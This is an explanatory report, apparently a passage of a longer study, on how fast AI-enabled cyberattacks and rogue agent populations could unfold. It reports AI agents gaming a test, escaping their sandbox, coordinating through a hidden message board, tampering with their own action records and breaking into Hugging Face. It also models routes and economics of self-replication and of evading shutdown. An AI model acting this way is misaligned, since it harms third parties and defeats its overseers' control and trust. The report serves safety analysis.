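The most widely quoted figures on intruders' speed are for breakout time, and they come from a security vendor, CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) also reports an intrusion in which data began to leave the network within four minutes of first access.

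CrowdStrike sells protection against fast intruders, so it has a commercial reason to stress their speed. The company connects the acceleration with AI, but its average covers criminal intrusions in general and doesn't show how much of the change AI caused. Breakout time also excludes everything before first access, including the study of the target and failed attempts to get in.

If the figures are roughly right, a security team has about half an hour to confine a typical criminal to one machine. Missing that deadline makes the clean-up harder, but the intruder may still be hours or weeks from the data he wants.

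### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far an agent can get without human help. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tells a model to attack them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, from a first look around to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours.

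In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In three of ten attempts, the newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

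| Range | Model | Results published | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

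The 20 hours for The Last Ones is the time a human would need. The results show how many steps the model completed for a given amount of text processed, so they indicate how much an agent can do alone but not how quickly.

Completion times are available for Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI spent five months building. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately leave a path through the company's defences. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per successful run for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

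The newer model was almost three times as fast as its predecessor, although two models are too few to show a trend. At these speeds, a security team on duty could notice the attack and stop it, but fifteen hours would hardly be enough for two governments to agree on what was happening, let alone on a joint response.

### What a range without defenders cannot show

Nobody was trying to stop the models in either range. In The Last Ones, models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond to incidents. Staying hidden takes an intruder time, because it means moving carefully, waiting and sometimes giving up a promising route. The simulations don't show how much slower the models would be if they had to stay hidden, or whether they would finish at all.

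The simulations also leave out most of the beginning of an attack. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network. AISI meant to make this part of Zero Energy harder, but a set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the researchers as saying that the model therefore began "from a position of assumed compromise". The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.

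Some of the test's omissions may lead it to understate what the models can do. Larger budgets, better software around the model or a human adviser could all improve the results, which AISI regards as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A real network may also be no better watched than the simulated one, as the Mexican agencies' seven weeks suggest.

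Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the test as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* also reports his view that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. He recommended installing patches within hours instead of days on systems that must remain exposed to the internet.

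### How quickly the agents are improving

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

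Other measurements are similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software tasks in general, AISI calculates 4.2 months from data by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. AISI's own estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model from before Mythos Preview is left out. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, few of them have been timed with real people, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

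When the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles, it can work for longer before it gets stuck or needs help. In a campaign like that of GTG-1002, this would mean less checking and fewer pauses for the operators. The model does not attack twice as fast or reach twice as many victims, so these doubling times are not rates of escalation.

Attackers may also soon have capable agents that no developer can monitor. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because Claude runs on systems the company monitors, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Open-weight models are also cheaper. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an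 estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model.

Haigh expects the abilities seen in Zero Energy to reach open-weight models during 2027. Monitoring by developers does not guarantee detection even now, since the attacker in Mexico used two closed models for weeks. But when an attacker runs a private copy of such a model, no provider can notice the requests or ban the account, so detection would depend on the victims and their security teams.

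## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software, and left the test environment to look for ways to cheat. Monitoring by the AI's developer had exposed GTG-1002, but it helped little here. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were responsible.

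The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. METR published an outside investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on it at OpenAI's offices for six days. Hugging Face had published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, in late July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary of that reconstruction.

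| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet from a closed environment and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI lets the test continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
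| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the main model involved |
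| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

### Two months of early signs

OpenAI's agents could install software from an internal package server, and many had no other way to reach anything outside their own environment. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the server into a message board.

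OpenAI's narrative begins on 8 May, but its table of key events lists a file that an agent wrote to the server on 20 April. By 26 May, agents were using the server to reach the internet. That day they found login tokens (codes that work like passwords) that six Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used some of the tokens to create files and small programs on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode with the July attack.

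OpenAI's staff came across the agents' activity at least three times before the attack:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
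- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

After the third discovery, OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes the agents had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that a message board existed or understand what it meant. The responders to the June alert had seen the board, so their knowledge of it apparently never reached the people who approved the restart.

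The delay also affected the model that later led the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training this "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to the package server and the messages earlier agents had left there. OpenAI later found that some training tasks had rewarded cheating and the use of forbidden tools. Both behaviors became more common during training, and agents shared more serious information with each other. Stopping in May would have prevented some of this training as well as the later test runs.

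### From the restart to the break-in

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure their full ability. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of these are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

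The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents reached the internet three hours later. At about 23:00 on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help on what became the main message board. OpenAI dates the board's first entry to 16:01 that day. The two times probably refer to different steps, since METR says the agent posted its first message seven hours after learning that it could write to the server.

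Within an hour of that message, an agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. METR reports that the agents had a universal cheat within hours. The cheat would have worked, but the agents expected the scoring program to check their records and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. Although OpenAI had built no such check, the agents spent the next few days trying to fool it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

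The accounts differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face concluded that they came to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, found that they mainly wanted to know how the scoring worked. Many had already realized that their task had no solution.

On 10 July, agents found more exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. Some agents used the normal procedure to request access to private datasets and had to wait for an answer. The attack sped up the next day:

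| 11 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:38 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal secret credentials |
| 05:04 | Credentials from Hugging Face appear on the message board |
| 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 17:58 | Agents have confirmed that they control further servers |
| 22:43 | Agents hold a credential with administrator rights over several clusters, or groups of linked servers |

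The last of these times comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's reconstruction. OpenAI reports that the agents used the credential around midnight and went from running commands on one server to controlling machines in several clusters in under 13 hours.

Agents that had been working on other ways to cheat quickly switched to the attack. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one confirmed the first way in, and the share later rose above 90%. Altogether, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, 44% of them from 11 July. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's summary describes the attacker as a single agent, perhaps because the company could not see from outside how many agents were sharing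 their results.

Most of these agents stopped before anyone acted against them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline.

Later on 12 July, the remaining agents collected more credentials and downloaded a private set of test data. Early on 13 July, they copied private source code. Hugging Face then cut their access, and its record of the attack ends at 14:14 UTC that day.

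### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know which model the agents ran on. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI was a customer, so it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison, working from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists it under 16 July.

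An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. The alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems by agents in the same kind of test. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets and taken full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation of the same event.

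OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. But on 29 July, staff found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The refusals delayed the investigation. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and estimates that this let it finish in hours work that usually takes days.

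### Measuring each interval

| Measure | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset, first outside victim | First agents start, 7 July | Break-in at a rented computer, 9 July | 31–36 hours |
| Onset, Hugging Face | First agents start, 7 July | Server reveals credentials, 11 July | About 80 hours |
| Escalation | First command on a Hugging Face server | Control across several clusters | Under 13 hours |
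| Detection lag, Hugging Face | Server reveals credentials | Access cut off, 13 July | At most 58 hours |
| Detection lag, OpenAI | Server reveals credentials | Link to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |

The first victim was a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents used the customer's rented computer as a base. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, they were running commands there as administrator at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI dates the first command there to 08:30 and administrator access to 11:34.

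Accounts of the whole attack also start at different times. Willison (2026) counts from 8 July, while Hugging Face's record starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its figures to about four and a half days for the whole campaign, of which only about two and a half were inside its systems.

If the trigger is the failed attempt of 8 May rather than the restart on 7 July, the onset lasts 64 days, until the break-in at Hugging Face. It shortens to five days if any use of a stranger's login token counts as harm, because an agent used one on 13 May to search for a missing file. The July restart is a better starting point for judging how fast the agents worked, and the May attempt is better for judging how long OpenAI had to prevent the attack.

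The number of agents on the main board grew at an uneven rate, reaching 53 three hours after the first message and 76 after six hours. If one agent started the board, the number doubled about every half-hour for the first three hours, then slowed to a rate at which doubling would take nearly six hours. It later rose to 1,200, partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The agents recruited others that were already running rather than copying themselves, so these figures don't show how fast agents could multiply outside a laboratory.

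Inside Hugging Face, the agents were not especially quick compared with human criminals. They took nearly two hours after running their first command to confirm control of further servers. CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminals is 29 minutes, though the two figures measure slightly different things. The agents' advantage was probably that they tried many routes at once and shared whatever worked.

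Hugging Face has not said exactly when it recognised the attack, so its detection lag could be shorter than 58 hours. Several of its security tools had produced warnings, but according to noze nobody connected them in time. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

How much people can undo depends on what the agents took. Replacing a stolen credential makes it useless, and Hugging Face could rebuild the servers the agents had entered. It found no tampering with the models and software it distributes, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. But nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of the private data and source code. METR describes a sharp rise in agents downloading private datasets at about 06:00 on 11 July, less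 than 90 minutes after the server first exposed its credentials.

The damage was repairable partly because the agents were careful. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, told Fortune that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that simulates the command without carrying it out. Real deletions could have made recovery much harder without changing how fast the attack spread.

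### Hours to escalate, months to prevent

Once the agents could run commands inside Hugging Face, no government could have helped in time. The first command ran on Saturday afternoon, and the agents controlled machines in several clusters before dawn on Sunday. No person approved any of the steps in between. Willison highlights Hugging Face's conclusion that ordinary weaknesses do defenders more harm when attacks run at machine speed, because agents can test more paths and replace failed ones faster.

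Even so, 13 hours is much longer than the ten minutes Slammer took or the minutes in Ruhl's scenario. The attack was too fast for diplomacy, but a security team on duty that had recognised the first warnings on Saturday morning would have had most of a day to shut the agents out before they gained control across clusters.

The two months before the attack support the slow view. OpenAI could have ended the danger at any point by stopping a test on its own computers, which required no negotiation and would have delayed only its research. Detection and notification largely worked after the June alert, but decision-making then failed, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and it is now writing severity-based thresholds of the kind Somani and colleagues found missing in 2025.

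Those signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Models often cheat on tests, and OpenAI notes that every current frontier model does so in some form. The staff who saw a few agents leaving notes on a server in May had little reason to expect an attack on another company in July. The signs appeared over 64 days, but OpenAI had less time than that to prepare because it first had to recognize what they meant. Its response to the takeover it found on 5 July is harder to excuse. Agents had gained administrator control of a server, and OpenAI resumed the same kind of test two days later.

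For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, nobody could publicly say who had attacked it. Schneier, a security expert, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Governments would then have spent those four days guessing whether a state had ordered the attack. The attacker was identified through a match between two companies' records, which came to light because one company asked the other for help. Companies in rival countries might not have asked. A direct line of communication between governments could not have stopped the agents on 11 July, but it could have helped to establish afterwards that they had acted without orders.

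### What the investigators could and could not check

METR and Redwood examined the fast phase closely but barely looked at the slow phases. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records METR and Redwood read date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the events of May, the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The account of what OpenAI's staff noticed before the attack, and why they did not act, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. This account is the main evidence for the view that AI emergencies unfold slowly.

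The investigators had good access within those limits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The investigators estimate that this material covers a little over 90% of what the agents did there between 7 and 13 July. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, and METR states that any removals important to the conclusions are disclosed in the text.

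The records were far too long for METR's three investigators to read, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators took a while to notice, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it deliberately. METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. METR also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, so its figures for hourly growth are approximate.

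In about 7% of the transcripts, an attacking agent had tampered with its own record, making it show one action while another ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but it could have missed more skilful tampering.

Hugging Face's reconstruction has different gaps. It counts only the actions that the company could recover from its own systems and from the computer that the agents had used as a base. Outside specialists supported the work, but Hugging Face was reporting on an attack against itself. Dubach also warns against reading too much into some of the company's reassurances. Hugging Face found no bulk theft in the logs it examined, but that does not prove that nothing left the network. OpenAI later reported that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories.

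### From event to disclosure

Outsiders learned of the different parts of the case after very different delays:

| Event | Who learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' takeover of the package server, found on 5 July | The software's maker, on 6 July | 1 day |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | The public, from Hugging Face on 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in | The public, from OpenAI on 21 July | 10 days after the break-in, 1 day after OpenAI knew |
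| First attempt to reach the internet, 8 May | The public, from OpenAI's conference talk on 5 August | 89 days |

OpenAI published quickly once it had linked the attack to its agents. It took much longer to disclose behaviour that had not yet hurt anyone badly. The decision to let the test continue after the June alert appears in the report of 26 August, 60 days later, but not in Willison's timeline of the earlier talk.

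The package server case shows that a warning can come faster. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server's maker within a day, following a routine that security researchers have long used. Hugging Face, whose users' login tokens the agents had been using since May, had no comparable warning before the attack.

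## How fast a population of rogue AI agents could grow

OpenAI could stop the agents behind the July attack because they ran on its own computers. No single owner could switch off rogue agents running on chips they had rented or taken over, and the agents could use whatever they earned or seized to start more copies. Nobody has recorded such a population outside a test. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

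To multiply, a rogue AI agent has to obtain money or access, use it to get computing power, and start a copy. Both agents must then keep running long enough to repeat the cycle. The slowest step, which is rarely the copying, limits how fast the population grows.

### Copying a model and running the copy

The largest model that Air and colleagues copied has about 119 gigabytes of weights. Sending that much data takes 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. In their tests, a full replication, including installing the software that runs the model, took 30 to 60 minutes.

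The copy then needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights, and electricity, cooling and a network connection for as long as it runs. The hourly price of a rented server covers all of this. In May 2026, Air and colleagues put the rent of one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, at $1–2 an hour. One A100 is enough for a small model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Their largest model, with 122 billion, needs two of the newer H100 chips, which together rent for $5–8 an hour. A day therefore costs $24–48 for the small model and $120–192 for the large one.

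The most capable models would cost far more to run. Developers rarely publish the sizes of these models, but one with five terabytes of weights would need 63 H100s just to hold them, at roughly $3,800–6,000 a day. A rogue population could hardly afford copies this capable, so it would have to choose between them and cheaper copies that earn little.

### A population that pays its own rent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence for an AI agent. At the first, a person pays for the agent's accounts and chips. At the second, the agent earns enough to pay for itself, but closing its only account still shuts it down. At the third, it starts copies of itself elsewhere, and the population survives if new copies appear faster than people take them down. At the fourth, it can also revise its own code and strategies when conditions change.

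The second level has a break-even condition. Expected income must at least cover the cost of running the model, hosting, outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that only breaks even can stay online indefinitely but cannot multiply, because every new copy has a set-up cost. If r is an agent's daily income, c its daily running cost and S the set-up cost of another copy, and if agents spend their whole surplus on copies, then:

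growth rate per day = (r − c) / S

doubling time = 0.693 × S / (r − c)

The factor 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose each agent earns $60 a day and rents an A100 at $1.50 an hour, so c is $36 a day. Suppose also that setting up another copy costs $240, including fees and failed attempts. Each agent has $24 left over each day, so it can pay for a copy in ten days. The population grows by 10% a day and doubles every 6.9 days. Starting from one agent, it would reach 1,000 after 69 days and a million after 138 if nothing slowed its growth.

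| Change to the example | Surplus per agent per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24 | 6.9 days |
| Income of $120 a day | $84 | 2.0 days |
| Income of $30 a day | −$6 | None, agents cannot pay their rent |
| Rent of $1 an hour | $36 | 4.6 days |
| Rent of $2 an hour | $12 | 14 days |
| Rent of $2.50 an hour | $0 | None |
| Providers close 5% of accounts a day | $24 | 14 days |
| Providers close 10% of accounts a day | $24 | None, closures cancel out new copies |

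The doubling time depends on the margin between income and rent. Halving income from $120 to $60 slows growth, and halving it again to $30 stops it. When the margin is thin, a small change in income or rent can determine whether the population grows at all. The range of A100 prices alone moves the doubling time from under five days to two weeks.

There is little evidence on what an agent could earn. Qu and colleagues cite a report of one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, which would not cover the rent in the example. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects, on which leading agents completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Both results are from 2025, and newer models can probably do better.

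The rent per agent could also be lower, because one chip can often serve several agents at once. If four agents shared an A100, each would pay $9 a day, and even the blogging agent would have about $20 left.

Rogue agents might earn more from crime than from blogging, and crime is hard to stop. Stopping them from spending the money looks easier, because they would have to buy from companies that can check who their customers are. But small servers with a few chips are an ordinary product, so a provider cannot easily tell a rogue customer from thousands of legitimate ones.

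At $36 a day each, 10,000 agents would owe about $131 million a year in rent, and a million would owe $13 billion. Long before the population reached a million, the copies would also depress their own income by competing with each other for the same work or the same victims.

Chips would run short too. If only 10,000 were available, the limit would barely slow growth in the example at first. With the correction (1 − N/K), the population would reach 5,000 after 92 days, compared with 85 days without a limit, and would then level off. Scarcity would probably limit growth sooner by raising rents, because growth in the example stops at a rent of $2.50 an hour.

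### Taking over other people's machines

Agents that break into machines don't have to rent them. Air and colleagues told a model to break into a test server, install a working copy of itself there and let the copy continue. In one run, a small open-weight model spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

At about 54 minutes per copy, one agent would become a million in 18 hours if every copy kept making another at that pace. The same model succeeded in only a third of its attempts in the standard version of the test, excluding runs in which it refused the task. If each attempt takes an hour and one in three works, the population would double about every 2.4 hours and reach a million in two days.

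Growth would be much slower on real networks. Each test server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agent knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. If an agent took three days on average to find one, the population would double every two or three days whether copying took 30 minutes or 60. Growth would also stop once the agents had used up the suitable servers, which are still a small fraction of those on the internet.

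The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also expects defenders to notice an intruder sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for every new machine. This objection is convincing for ordinary offices but weaker for companies that run AI models, which routinely transfer that much data and own most of the machines the agents could use.

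Smaller models could avoid the shortage of suitable servers. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, considers models that spread across household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the separate steps of replication but make mistakes when combining them.

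GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match them by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that replicators could become possible soon afterwards. They expect a population of replicators to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days.

| Route | Likely doubling time | Main limit | Who could cut it off |
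|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | About a week in the example | Income and rent | Cloud providers |
| Taking over servers with AI chips | Hours in tests, probably days in practice | Few suitable and vulnerable servers | The owners of the servers |
| Taking over household devices | Days | Weak hardware and small models | No central authority |

### How shutdowns change the growth rate

In the renting example, a copy needs ten days to earn the price of another. If providers close accounts after ten days on average, each agent pays for an average of one successor, so the effective reproduction number is 1 and the population stays level. The number rises to 2 if accounts last 20 days on average, and falls to 0.5 if they last five. Providers could stop growth without finding every account, as long as they closed the average one in less than ten days.

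Agents that take over machines leave defenders less time. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent that needed three days per copy could make three copies in that time, and each copy would already be making copies of its own.

The calculation changes if agents work together. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population that makes a joint attempt to add members:

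τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

Here N is the number of agents, dN/dt is how fast that number changes, and τ is the length of one attempt. p(N) is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new agents a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the share of agents lost during the attempt. The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

If the agents work alone, each one's chance of success is the same however many there are. If they share discoveries, that chance, p(N), rises with the population size N, and there can be a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survived longer in groups.

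In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to offset its losses. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4% of its previous value. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink, even though a population of more than about 463 would grow.

The critical size is extremely sensitive to shutdowns. If the share of agents lost in each attempt doubles, the critical size under the formula rises to about 1.7 million. Chip scarcity that halves κ has the same effect, because μ and κ affect the critical size only through their ratio. If teamwork helps twice as much, the critical size falls to about 86.

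Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers for illustration and do not claim that current agents are near a threshold. They also assume that chips never run out and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones, both of which favour growth. Measurements are scarce. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cyber tasks cover groups of no more than 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their abilities change at each step.

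### When dispersal makes the event irreversible

The number of agents is a poor guide to whether people can still stop them. A thousand agents with one cloud provider could disappear in an afternoon, while fifty agents on devices in thirty countries might outlast every attempt to find them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, separates cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases in which it is impossible. He divides the costly ones into three classes by how much infrastructure people would have to restrict:

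- Class 0 needs only targeted measures, at most the disruption of a single data centre.
- Class 1 justifies shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network.
- Class 2 justifies an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which could affect billions of people.

A growing population of rogue agents could move up these classes without becoming more intelligent. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has gained independence but still depends on identifiable chips and networks. During this period, a Class 0 response could be enough. He contrasts this system with a swarm of fairly weak agents, which would be hard to eradicate because they are spread across cloud servers and consumer devices and keep copying themselves.

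Cutting off the network or the chips also doesn't remove every copy. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions too early would bring back the original danger. In the renting example, if defenders shut down 999 of 1,000 agents and then lift the restrictions, the population is back to 1,000 after 69 days. But if agents depend on collaboration, as in Crawley and Tanaka's example, defenders could leave 400 running, because a group that small dies out by itself. Officials would need to know which kind of population they faced before deciding when to switch the networks back on.

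A loss of control can be irreversible without being catastrophic. Stix and colleagues call an event a "deviation" if it does some harm but is relatively easy to contain, and a "bounded" loss of control if it does great damage and is difficult to contain. A swarm that earned just enough to rent the computers it ran on would fit neither category well, because nobody could get rid of it but it might do little damage for years.

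### Tests of the component skills

RepliBench, AISI's test of the separate skills that self-replication requires, covers obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a secured system, installing them on new machines and staying there. AISI reports that in April 2025 the best model could complete more than half the tasks in 15 of 20 task families within ten tries per task. It also found that models were good at dealing with companies that rent out chips, but struggled to install themselves, keep their access and pass the identity checks that some providers require.

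AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains the latest published results, from the third quarter of 2025. Success rates on the self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's judgement that models were still "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", and adds that there was no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously.

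These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, broke into a server and installed a working copy of an open-weight model in 6% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. Those tests covered the whole sequence, whereas RepliBench scores each skill separately. Neither evaluation required an agent to earn money or survive for weeks against people trying to shut it down, and the doubling time in the renting example depends mostly on these two abilities.

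### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the July attack for METR and Redwood Research, thinks agents may soon be able to sustain a rogue population inside an AI company. In an essay published the same week as the investigation, she said the attack felt closer to a full AI takeover than to the cheating by AI models that she knew of from six months earlier. She expected the most advanced agents to be capable of a lasting, hidden "rogue deployment" within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

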